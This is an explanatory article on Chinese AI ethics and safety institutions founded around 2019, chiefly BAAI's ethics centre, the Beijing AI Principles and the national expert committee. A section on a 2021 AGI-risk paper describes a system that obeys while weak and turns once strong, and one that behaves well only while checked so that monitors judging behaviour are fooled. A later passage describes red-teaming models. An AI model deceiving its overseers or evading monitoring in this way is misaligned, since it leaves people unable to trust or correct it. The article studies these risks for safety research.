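# Chinese AI ethics and safety research centres founded around 2019, and what they studied

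## Why China founded AI ethics and safety centres around 2019

Between 2018 and 2020, Chinese ministries, city governments, academies and universities set up the country's first institutions to study the ethics, governance and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). They include a centre inside the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed non-profit laboratory; an expert committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology; a joint Chinese-British centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and two institutes at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Computer scientists, policy scholars and a former vice minister of foreign affairs led them.

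Much of the impetus for the centres came from a national plan that the government published in 2017. Chinese officials also wanted a say in the ethical principles for AI that governments, companies and engineering bodies abroad were writing. Fear of catastrophe played a smaller part at first. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces that fear to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) dates its emergence among the scientific elite only from about 2020, when most of the new institutions already existed.

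### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the plan is mainly an industrial programme, though it pairs the economic goals for each of three dates with goals for regulation and ethics. By 2020, China was to catch up with the leading countries, build a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan, and have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas. By 2025, the industry was to pass 400 billion yuan, and the state was to have initial laws, ethical norms and what the translators call "AI security assessment and control capabilities". By 2030, China was to lead the world in AI, with an industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and a fuller body of law and ethics.

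The Council also told researchers to study civil and criminal responsibility for harm done by AI systems, privacy and property, and ways to trace a decision back to someone accountable for it. They were to start with driverless cars and service robots, because these were closest to use. The Council asked for a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and for Chinese participation in international work on "robot alienation", which seems to mean machines departing from their makers' purposes. On risk more generally, it told officials to watch employment in the near term and "social ethics" in the long term, which are quite different concerns from people losing control of very capable systems.

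The Council placed an office for carrying out the plan inside the Ministry of Science and Technology and promised support for "all kinds of think tanks" that would study major questions about AI. The office later created the national expert committee. In the notice introducing its 2019 principles, *新一代人工智能治理原则*, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence says its purpose is to strengthen research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI and to promote its global governance. This is almost the wording of the plan. The industry ministry wrote its own follow-up, a three-year plan with more immediate guidance and some measurable targets up to 2020 (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018).

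A scholar who proposed an ethics centre in 2018 could cite a document in which the State Council, China's cabinet, had asked for one by 2020. In the same document, the Council recommended using AI to detect "group cognition and psychological changes" in the population to keep society stable, which limited what such a centre could comfortably criticise.

### Sponsors and hosts

No single ministry ran the field. *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* (Arcesati, 2021), a study for the German China institute MERICS, describes a debate among many organisations, which the party-state oversees and keeps within limits. The Ministry of Science and Technology had the strongest claim to lead because it was responsible for the plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology worked through its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and through an alliance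 of companies and universities that the think tank led.

City governments took up ethics as part of their promotion of AI. Beijing issued an AI action plan and opened BAAI on 14 November 2018, as Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) reported. The science minister and the mayor attended, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018). Shanghai formed a working group on AI governance in July 2020, a month after the eastern city of Jinan announced plans for a committee. The science ministry encouraged such efforts in its AI "pilot zones", which numbered 15 by March 2021, according to Arcesati.

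The two national academies under the State Council, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), both did research on AI ethics, some of it with grants from the National Social Science Fund. At CASS, the philosopher Duan Weiwen leads a centre on science, technology and society. Universities also founded centres, in one case with a foreign partner. The web edition of Arcesati's MERICS study, *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, records that Peking University and the Berggruen Institute, an American foundation, established the Berggruen China Center in 2018, with AI ethics among its main subjects.

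A university centre depends on its host university for nearly everything. In July 2018, Peking University set out its terms in trial rules, *北京大学实体研究机构管理办法（试行）*, for institutes with their own posts and resources. An "independent" institute can have its own personnel account, financial account and official seal, and it manages its own research and support staff. An "attached" institute has the financial account and the seal, but a university department handles its hiring. Professors at both hold joint appointments with a department. Academic committees examine each proposal, then the university's Party standing committee decides whether to create the institute, what resources it gets and who directs it. Experts review every institute after five years. A donor or partner must normally pay the promised money before organisers can apply. If the money later stops and nobody replaces it, the university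 closes the institute.

Many centres have far less than this. Under East China Normal University's *华东师范大学非实体研究机构管理办法（2019 年修订）* (2019), a "non-entity" institute carries the university's name but gets no administrative rank, staff posts, budget or premises. Southeast University's *东南大学虚体科研机构管理办法（试行）* (2024) has much the same terms, so the pattern has lasted. The members of such a centre are normally professors with posts elsewhere, so outsiders can learn little from its name and launch ceremony about how many people actually work there.

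BAAI is a different kind of host, which Beijing runs under special 2018 rules for "new-type" research institutions. At a conference about a year after the opening, its dean, Huang Tiejun, said that BAAI gave targeted support to selected scientists while protecting the interests of the universities and companies already in the field, Huanqiu reported. In practice, BAAI could fund a professor's research while the professor stayed at a university.

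None of these arrangements makes a centre independent of the state. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese institutions that do safety work, cites the judgement that the Communist Party has extensive control over universities' administration, staffing and research priorities. MERICS nevertheless warns against treating all the research as a government project, and believes many scholars sincerely want to make AI beneficial and maintain cooperation with the West.

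### What "AI safety" means in Chinese

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In English, safety usually means the absence of accidental harm, and security means protection from attack or from political threats. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* points out that *anquan* is the second half of the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". The translators of the 2017 plan rendered it as "safe" in "safe, reliable, and controllable development" and as "security" in "AI security assessment", which appears in the target for 2025.

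The ambiguity makes it harder to judge how seriously Chinese institutions take the dangers of AI. For years senior leaders repeated that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan concludes from the context that they mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, not the behaviour of the systems. The internet regulator's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, China's first AI regulations, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations to prevent politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights. A centre with *anquan* in its name may study loss of human control, hacking or censorship, and one has to read its publications to find out which.

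It helps to distinguish four fields, though a single Chinese centre may work in several of them. AI ethics is the study of which uses and designs of AI are right, fair or harmful. For example, researchers supported by the Chinese Academy of Sciences examined the problems that arise when families bring robots into the home. AI governance means the rules, bodies and agreements people use to steer AI, from company codes to treaties. One governance question is who should be legally responsible when a driverless car crashes.

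Technical safety is engineering research that makes AI systems reliable, testable and controllable. It includes alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what people intend and value. Arcesati notes that Chinese companies were doing some technical safety research before the government took much interest, including work on defences against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a deep-learning system produce a wrong result.

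Long-term risk is the harm that people expect from future, more capable AI, including loss of human control. The best-known early Chinese statement of this risk is a 2021 paper co-written by Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who has lectured the Party's Politburo on AI. Gao and his colleagues argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, could quickly far surpass people if it were able to improve itself, and that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". The paper's English title uses "Security Risks" where most English-speaking researchers would have written "safety".

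Early research focused mainly on ethics and governance. Arcesati reviewed Chinese academic publications since 2017 and found that most authors described in general terms how AI was changing society and then proposed norms or regulations. Critical studies of particular applications were rare.

### The wave of principles

The Chinese centres were founded while governments and organisations around the world were rushing to write principles for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) reviewed these efforts as of June 2019. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China, had just released its principles. Ministers of the G20, which does include China, had agreed that month on a non-binding set derived from them. An expert group of the European Union had published guidelines, and the engineering association IEEE had involved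 hundreds of people in drafting its own. Governments were also founding new bodies. Britain, for example, had opened a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had not yet produced anything substantial.

Chinese organisations published AI principles in the same period. The internet companies Baidu and Tencent published theirs in 2018. In May 2019, BAAI issued the Beijing AI Principles and the industry ministry's alliance issued a draft pledge of self-discipline. The national expert committee issued its *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 17 June 2019. Daly and colleagues ranked China and the European Union as the large jurisdictions with the most state-led or state-supported initiatives. The United States government had done less until early 2019.

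The centres were partly a bid for international influence. Chinese officials encouraged scholars to join foreign discussions of AI ethics to gain what they call "discourse power", the ability to set the terms of an international debate. New institutions could also produce ethics principles quickly. BAAI published its principles six months after opening, and drafting a set was the national committee's main task that year.

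Daly and colleagues found that the Chinese principles, like those of other countries, lacked legal enforcement. Two years later, Arcesati still found a large gap between principle and practice. Arcesati thought the gap was wider in China than elsewhere because the Party uses AI as a tool of rule and puts political security above individual rights.

### The foundings from 2018 to 2020

Several of the new institutions exist to give advice or hold meetings, and have few full-time researchers. Arcesati counted seven members on the national expert committee, including executives of the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) does policy research and organises meetings, and Elmgren and Guest found that it shares many staff with the university's Center for International Security and Strategy. Technical safety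 work had even less institutional support. A Chinese AI researcher told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that many colleagues had so far done it out of personal motivation and on their own time, with no assurance that it would help their careers.

The same few people were also involved in several of these organisations. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), headed BAAI's ethics centre and sat on the national committee. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, chaired that committee and leads I-AIIG, where the former diplomat Fu Ying is honorary chair. Singer and colleagues name all three among the builders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Concordia AI, an independent AI safety and governance organisation in Beijing,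 is outside this circle. Its founder, Brian Tse, was a guest on Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*.

| Founded | Body | Host or sponsor | Head | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Berggruen China Center | Peking University and the Berggruen Institute | Song Bing | Engage Chinese thinkers on global challenges, AI ethics among them |
| 2018 | Center for International Security and Strategy | Tsinghua University | Fu Ying | Research and expert dialogue on international security, including AI |
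| November 2018 | BAAI | City of Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology | Huang Tiejun, first dean | Support scientists in fundamental AI research |
| 2019 | BAAI's ethics and safety centre | BAAI | Zeng Yi | Study AI ethics, governance and sustainable development |
| By June 2019 | National expert committee | Plan office in the Ministry of Science and Technology | Xue Lan | Strengthen research on legal, ethical and social issues; promote global governance |
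| By 2020 | China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance | CASIA | Zeng Yi, on the Chinese side | Joint Chinese-British work on ethics and governance |
| April 2020 (approved) | I-AIIG | Tsinghua University | Xue Lan | Contribute "Chinese wisdom" to the international governance of AI |

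## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and its ethics and safety centre

In May 2019 BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles, which TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) called the first declaration of AI principles from China's public sector. Zeng Yi, the head of BAAI's ethics and safety centre, led the drafting. But ethics was a side activity at BAAI. Its backers wanted fundamental research, and BAAI put most of its effort into recruiting scientists, building data sets and, later, training large models.

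### Founders and money

Beijing's science and technology commission and the government of Haidian, the district around Peking and Tsinghua universities, set up BAAI with support from the science ministry, according to *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of the ChinAI newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) lists the other backers as Peking University, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the companies Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi. Zhang Hongjiang chaired the board. Seven scientists, including Gao Wen and the American computer scientists John Hopcroft and Michael Jordan, formed an academic advisory committee, Huanqiu reported.

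BAAI's largest early programme was a grant scheme. BAAI planned to choose 300 scholars over three years and give each about $71,000 a year, which would have cost some $21 million annually at full size. Huang Tiejun, the dean, said scholars could work on anything except topics on a "negative list". BAAI did not publish the list, so outsiders cannot tell whether it excluded any questions about ethics or politics.

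By the end of October 2019 BAAI had chosen 69 scholars. DigiChina counted 65, of whom 47 were established researchers and 18 were rising ones, and found that only four worked in the private sector. BAAI's four research focuses were then the mathematical foundations of AI, machine learning, system structures and chips, and information retrieval. None was ethics or safety, so the grants probably went mostly to people making AI more capable.

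### The centre and its three names

BAAI had created the ethics centre by 31 October 2019, when Huang, speaking at BAAI's annual conference, listed it among the first year's results. DigiChina credits the centre with releasing the Beijing AI Principles, which came out on 25 May, so the centre probably existed by then, at least in name. DigiChina describes the centre's job as exploring principles of ethics and "safety or security" and then putting them into practice. This programme was less specific than that of BAAI's other centre, for open data, which was to set standards for sharing data, research the technology and build a platform.

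Zeng ran the centre while serving as deputy director of a brain-inspired AI group at CASIA. The two colleagues who studied AI principles with him in 2018 also worked at CASIA. The BAAI centre may well have depended on this group rather than on full-time staff.

Huang's speech used the Chinese name 智源人工智能伦理与安全研究中心, the research centre for AI ethics and *anquan*. Two other names soon appeared. The Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, a profile of Zeng as a fellow from 2018 to 2020, calls it the Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance, an English name Tsinghua University also used. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng* describes Zeng as the founding director of BAAI's Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development. That profile must date from April 2020 or later, because it also lists a post for him at I-AIIG. Baidu's online encyclopedia uses the "sustainable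 development" name in Chinese.

The "governance" name may be a loose translation, or a confusion with a centre for AI ethics and governance that Zeng directs at CASIA. The change from *anquan* to sustainable development looks more deliberate. By November 2020 Zeng was promoting a cooperation network on AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and a UN under-secretary-general had attended the launch of a related think tank. The new name fitted this work and would have been easier to explain abroad than *anquan*, which also means state security. It also removed safety from the centre's title just before Chinese scientists began to discuss the dangers of advanced AI more openly.

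Zeng later moved his main efforts elsewhere. He signed an international statement on AI safety in October 2023, and Tsinghua AIR, a Tsinghua institute for AI industry research, listed him among the signatories with only his CASIA posts. Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) names the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which he founded, but no centre at BAAI. Either BAAI had closed the centre by then or he no longer led it.

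### Linking AI Principles

Zeng studied other people's AI principles before he drafted any for BAAI. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets, of which 13 came from academic, non-profit and non-governmental groups, four from governments and ten from companies. A research centre of the science ministry supported the work. Nearly all the documents came from North America, Europe and Japan. One exception was the Harmonious AI Principles, which were on CASIA's own website. The comparison did not include the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent. TechNode observed that the two companies' representatives had mostly discussed their principles in Chinese, for a domestic audience.

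The researchers wanted to know which topics each document covered, even where organisations used different words for the same idea. They chose ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI or superintelligence. For each topic they wrote a list of keywords by hand, such as "validation" and "human control" for safety, and "cyberattack" and "hacks" for security.

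They then expanded the lists with word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors *u* and *v*, the measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A value near 1 means people use the two words in much the same way. The researchers ranked candidate words by their similarity to each keyword, read down the ranking until they met a word with a clearly different meaning, and dropped that word and everything below it. For the keyword "fairness", this method added "unfair" and "unfairness". A document counted as covering a topic if it contained any word on that topic's list. Its coverage score was the share of the ten topics it covered.

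Only one of the 27 documents covered all ten. The Harmonious AI Principles covered eight but went into little detail. The software company SAP wrote at length about collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety, but seems to have left out sharing, accountability and AGI. Companies in general wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, which the researchers suggested were sensitive subjects for them. Governments wrote more about security, and significantly less about accountability than the academic group did.

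The comparison between types of publisher deserves little weight because it includes only four government documents, two of them from the same Japanese ministry. Mentioning a topic once is much weaker than committing to act on it. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledged that the same word can mean different things. "Race" meant a competition between countries in one document and a ground for discrimination in another. "Self-improvement" was something to fear in an AI system but a duty for members of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

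The study ended with three recommendations that reappear in the Beijing AI Principles. It called for companies and academics to pay more attention to safety, and for people writing AI principles to plan for AGI and superintelligence, which most of the 27 documents ignored. It also called for them to move from "human-centred" design towards harmony between people and future AI, which Zeng and colleagues described as a "cognitive living system".

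Zeng kept adding to the collection, which had reached 76 sets by the end of October 2020. He reported then that none covered more than 70% of a more detailed list of topics (Zeng (2020), in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*). He concluded that principles from different places complete one another and should not compete. This is a reasonable reading of his data, and it also suited a Chinese institution that wanted its own principles to stand beside those of the OECD and the European Union.

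### Who wrote and endorsed the Beijing AI Principles

BAAI unveiled the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019, the date given in both the published text and Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). TechNode gives 28 May, which is probably when BAAI posted the text online.

Peking University, Tsinghua, CASIA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology endorsed the principles at the launch. So did an industry alliance whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. TechNode lists the three companies as individual endorsers, but Xinhua and the published text mention only the alliance, so it is doubtful that any of the three made a separate commitment.

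The State Council neither wrote nor endorsed the text. TechNode thought the science ministry had very likely approved it, since the ministry backs BAAI. The national expert committee issued its own eight principles three weeks later.

| Part | Principles |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Do good; for humanity; be responsible; control risks; be ethical; be diverse and inclusive; open and share |
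| Use | Use wisely and properly; informed consent; education and training |
| Governance | Optimizing employment; harmony and cooperation; adaptation and moderation; subdivision and implementation; long-term planning |

Much of the part on research and development resembles what other organisations were publishing, with calls for developers to respect privacy, dignity, freedom and rights, reduce bias, and make their systems easier to explain and audit. The principle on openness is more pointed. It encourages open AI platforms to avoid monopolies over data and platforms, and several of the companies behind BAAI and the alliance owned such platforms.

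The part on use, which is the shortest, requires users to know enough about a system to operate it as its designers intended. It also recommends training to help people adapt to AI "in psychological, emotional and technical aspects". The part on governance urges caution about applications that could have huge effects on employment. It also calls for regular revisions of the rules as AI develops and more detailed guidelines for particular fields.

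### Four of the clauses

**Control risks.** Developers should keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of their systems. Robustness here means that a system still works when conditions change or someone interferes with it, and controllability means that people can direct or stop it. The English version calls for "security" for the data, "safety and security" for the AI system itself and "safety" for the environment in which it operates. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so it cannot make this distinction by itself. The clause sets no test that a system has to pass, so a developer could satisfy it by making continuous efforts, however modest.

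The principle of informed consent holds that people should know how a system affects their rights and interests, and agree to it. It also calls for reasonable ways to revoke data and services when "unexpected circumstances" occur, because people can consent only to what they can foresee. Someone might accept face recognition at an office entrance, for example, and later learn that the operator had used the images for something else. Revocation would let that person withdraw the images and leave the service. The principle does not specify who decides that circumstances are unexpected, or how an operator should withdraw data from a model that has already learned from it.

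The COVID-19 pandemic soon raised the same issue. In May 2020 BAAI published a survey of 1,137 people, including respondents from every Chinese province and some Chinese speakers in ten other countries. According to Zeng, respondents still cared about privacy during the pandemic but were more willing to give access to facial data where there were serious security concerns. He also observed that very few AI applications start with an announced end date. An end date would give people some of the protection intended by the revocation clause without each of them having to ask for it.

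The principle on harmony and cooperation presents joint work across disciplines, organisations and regions as a way to avoid a "malicious AI race". It does not define "malicious", but the term presumably refers to rivals skipping precautions or developing AI to harm one another. Ordinary competition had to remain acceptable, because BAAI owed its existence to the competitive goals of the 2017 plan. The principle calls for sharing experience of governance, but it sets no limit on military uses or the speed of development.

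The same principle refers to "Optimizing Symbiosis", an idea Zeng traces to Confucian harmony. He uses it to mean that countries and cultures can cooperate while remaining different, and that people and AI might eventually do the same. In his 2020 slides, he contrasts this with the view of AI as a competitor or enemy, which he associates with most Western societies.

The last of the 15 Beijing AI Principles, on long-term planning, encourages "continuous research" on the risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), and "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. TechNode cited this clause, along with the document's division into research, use and governance, as evidence that it had more substance than the OECD's principles. Few official or semi-official documents of the time mentioned superintelligence. But the clause doesn't require anyone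 to assess a system for such risks before building it, or make anyone responsible for deciding when the risks have become too great.

The science ministry's attitude was cooler. At BAAI's conference that October, the vice minister, Li Meng, said that strong AI, a Chinese term for AGI, was still rather distant. He warned against "deifying" AI, by which he meant mistaking the future for the present and becoming afraid of it. In the same speech he asked people to pay attention to AI's effects on ethics, law and society, so he was objecting to alarm about AGI rather than to concern about ethics.

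### Practice and the principles for children

TechNode believed the drafters were sincere, but found the principles hard to take seriously given the Chinese state's use of AI for mass surveillance, especially of some ethnic groups. In August 2018, researchers funded by the National Natural Science Foundation had published a paper on models that identify people's ethnicity. In the month of the launch, Alibaba, a member of the alliance that endorsed the principles, brought its "smart city" system to Shanghai with 1,100 facial-recognition cameras. The Beijing principles contain no clause on state surveillance, and BAAI had no authority to enforce one.

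DigiChina was more hopeful, arguing that BAAI was well placed to turn "still vague principles" into practice because of its links with officials, companies and academics, and that the text might guide later regulation. The first notable attempt at more detail was a 2020 set of principles on AI for children.

*Artificial Intelligence for Children* contains 19 principles under four headings: values, rights, responsibilities and governance. Part of the text is based on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. It is more specific about consent than the 2019 principles. It says children and their guardians should be able to consent, refuse, erase data and revoke an authorisation without needing an unexpected event as a reason. Developers should tell children when they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content, and fit explanations to a child's age. Because nobody yet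 knew much about how AI affects children's minds and behaviour, it says products for them should meet higher standards of reliability and control than other products.

The principles for children also call for laws, and for severe punishment of people and groups that use AI to infringe children's rights. The 2019 principles contain nothing as strong. Fifteen organisations endorsed the new principles, including the phone maker Xiaomi, Megvii, and the education companies TAL and Gaosi. Some of these companies were in businesses that the new principles would restrict.

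Zeng publicly criticised such businesses while heading the centre inside BAAI. He argued in 2020 that facial and emotion recognition in classrooms had changed relations between teachers and students "in a bad and unreliable way", and he imagined a pupil who had grown up under these systems refusing to study AI. He also criticised the software that set delivery times for food couriers, which he said pushed riders to break traffic rules and risk their lives. His slides linked to reports about Meituan, one of BAAI's own backers. The children's principles are more cautious and do not mention emotion recognition in classrooms.

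### Jeffrey Ding's doubt

After BAAI's conference in October 2019, Ding asked what BAAI was contributing to AI research. Huang Tiejun had said that BAAI released the world's largest data set for object detection (finding and labelling things in images). Ding looked up the paper that introduced the data set, Objects365, and found that it was Megvii's work, with Megvii's chief scientist as the supervising author. The acknowledgements listed BAAI as one of three funders, alongside a national and a city programme that already existed.

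Ding had the same doubt about BAAI's joint laboratories. BAAI had two, with Megvii and JD.com, and planned ten. Ding could not see why these companies would not work with Tsinghua or another university instead. He thought BAAI might be supplying extra money or coordination, but his "cynical take" was that it mostly produced publicity and let officials believe they were doing exciting things with AI.

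Ding made an exception for ethics and safety, where he did not deny that BAAI was doing good work. The exception makes sense because a new body with official support can bring universities and companies together to sign a text more easily than a single professor can, whereas Megvii could build a data set by itself. But Ding made the remark in passing, and the work he had covered was the principles, so the remark is weak evidence that BAAI was doing technical research on safety.

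BAAI later answered part of the doubt by training its own models. In 2021 it announced WuDao 2.0, a model for text and images with 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had a tenth as many, though parameter count is a poor guide to quality. Once BAAI was building large models, questions about the safety of such systems also applied to its own work.

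### The 2021 article on AGI

Huang Tiejun had thought about machines surpassing people for years before BAAI opened. According to Logogram's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he saw no fundamental barrier to building a "superbrain" in a 2015 article. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but acknowledged that people might meet "angels or devils". He also co-wrote *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) with people outside Zeng's centre. The paper reviews Chinese principles and the first Chinese projects on technology for governing AI.

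Gao Wen and six colleagues warned of catastrophe from AGI in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Liu Yuqing was the first author, and Huang, BAAI's dean, was the sixth. A Chinese Academy of Engineering project on the *anquan* and "autonomous control" of AI supported the paper. Zeng was not an author, so the paper shows what BAAI's dean thought about AGI and is not a product of the ethics centre.

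The paper lists three sources of danger. First, people may not understand how a model reaches its results. If a diagnostic system doesn't explain which factors it considered, for instance, doctors can judge its reliability only from statistics. Second, algorithms and hardware can fail when a situation breaks their designers' assumptions, as when a European rocket failed because a number had more digits than the hardware could handle. The third source is the "uncontrollability of consciousness", which includes runaway self-improvement.

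To assess these risks, they recommend looking at a system's capability, motivation and behaviour. They consider capability critical once a computer can design intelligence without human help. On motivation, they borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system obeys while it is weak and may stop once it is strong enough. On behaviour, they compare people and AGI to an employer and an agent whom the employer cannot fully supervise. An AGI could change its strategy as circumstances change, so good conduct in early tests would not show that it will be reliable later.

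Their technical remedies include interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and common standards for model design, training, data and safety. They also sketch a system in which a "value network" would guide an "action network" that carries out behaviour. Engineers would find the value network very hard to inspect or constrain, so they would add explicit rules to the action network to block individual bad actions. Separate software would monitor the system's behaviour over time and interrupt it if it departed from the intended values.

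For the stage when people use AGI, the paper adopts Bostrom's four methods of choosing a system's motives. Engineers could specify rules or goals directly, limit the system's ambitions, start from a system with acceptable motives and then make it more capable, or give it a procedure for working out the right norms. The paper notes that direct specification is difficult, because a system given the goal of making people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. It also discusses loading human values into the system, so that the system would not need a rule for every situation.

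Logogram places the article among the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI but finds it confused, with good reason. The article calls evolutionary algorithms, which generate random candidates and keep the best, a feasible way to give AGI human values, but the next passage concludes that only a simulation of a whole human brain could reproduce those values. It calls for AGI to "learn to learn" and to develop a consciousness like ours, although elsewhere it treats consciousness as a source of danger. The conclusion calls for AGI to serve people passively and not to learn on its own initiative, which conflicts with the earlier call for it to "learn to learn".

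The argument about testing is better, and it does not depend on any theory of consciousness. If a capable system can behave well for as long as people are checking it, tests of behaviour are not enough. This also counts against one of the article's own remedies, monitoring software, which would judge the system by its behaviour too. Safety would then depend more on interpretability, which the article calls for but does not advance, and the article contains no experiments.

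Liu and colleagues wrote that Chinese researchers and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to making AGI safe, and that China's AGI safety research was behind the international frontier.

### From safety forums to FlagSafe

BAAI's annual conference covered safety from the start, so researchers who came for language models or chips could also hear about ethics. In 2019, one of its nine specialist forums was on AI ethics, safety and governance. That year's conference drew more than 100 invited experts and some 1,500 researchers, and the foreign speakers included the ethicists Wendell Wallach of Yale and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft.

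On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and foreign scientists met privately in Beijing to discuss AI safety. BAAI initiated the meeting, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), and Zhang Hongjiang and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had leading roles. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series in which Huang Tiejun also took part.

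In 2023 Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that asked developers to pause work on models larger than GPT-4 for six months. In a 2025 interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, but Logogram considers this implausible because OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime. But in the same interview he argued for speeding up work on defences rather than slowing progress. He has also called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted that it would happen.

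BAAI did not follow that advice with its own resources. Logogram judges that BAAI has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research, and contrasts it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institution, which does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. This fits BAAI's record up to 2025, in which the principles, the article on AGI and the meetings are much easier to find than safety experiments.

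In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, alleging that it was developing technology for military purposes. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to organisations on the list. The listing probably makes American universities and companies more wary of joint technical work, including work on safety, though scientists can still attend each other's conferences. BAAI kept its official support in China. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at the opening of its conference on 6 June 2025 (Beijing Daily, *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks*, 2025). He had spoken at the 2019 conference as vice mayor.

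BAAI made a more technical contribution in spring 2026 with FlagSafe, a platform for research on the safety of large models. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) lists six partners: Peking University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Beihang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering and Institute of Computing Technology. The platform brings together several of the partners' research projects in three areas.

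"Red team" work looks for risks. Red teams generally act as attackers, trying to make a model produce harmful output or ignore its restrictions. "Blue team" work develops defences, such as filters or further training that makes a model harder to manipulate. The "white box" projects examine the inside of a model to explain how it produces its behaviour, whereas a "black box" test looks only at inputs and outputs. This white box work addresses the problem of uninterpretable models that Huang and Gao wrote about in 2021, and it could help with systems that behave well only when tested.

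The announcement gives no test results and does not name the models or attacks. But through FlagSafe, BAAI is organising technical safety research across several institutions, which its ethics centre had not visibly done. The arrangement resembles the one Ding questioned in 2019, with BAAI's name on a platform and much of the research coming from its partners.

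## The national expert committee and the path from advice to rules

The Beijing AI Principles and the national expert committee's eight principles were not binding. Chinese ministries have since written binding rules, in 2023 for ethics reviews of scientific research in general and in 2026 for AI in particular. The idea that people must stay in control of AI appears in all of these documents, with a different meaning in each.

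### The committee and its members

The science ministry set up the committee in March 2019 to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation, according to its chair, Xue Lan, as reported by DigiChina. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives the date as February. Xue already sat on a separate advisory body for the 2017 plan, according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A member of that body said its job was to give strategic guidance, particularly on developing the AI industry. Xue was therefore advising on how to promote AI as well as how to govern it.

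The governance committee had seven members in June 2019. Xue was dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. Huang Tiejun came from Peking University, Li Renhan from Shanghai University, Gao Qiqi from the East China University of Political Science and Law, and Zeng Yi from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The two company members were Zhou Bowen of JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii. No member came from a ministry or from Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting.

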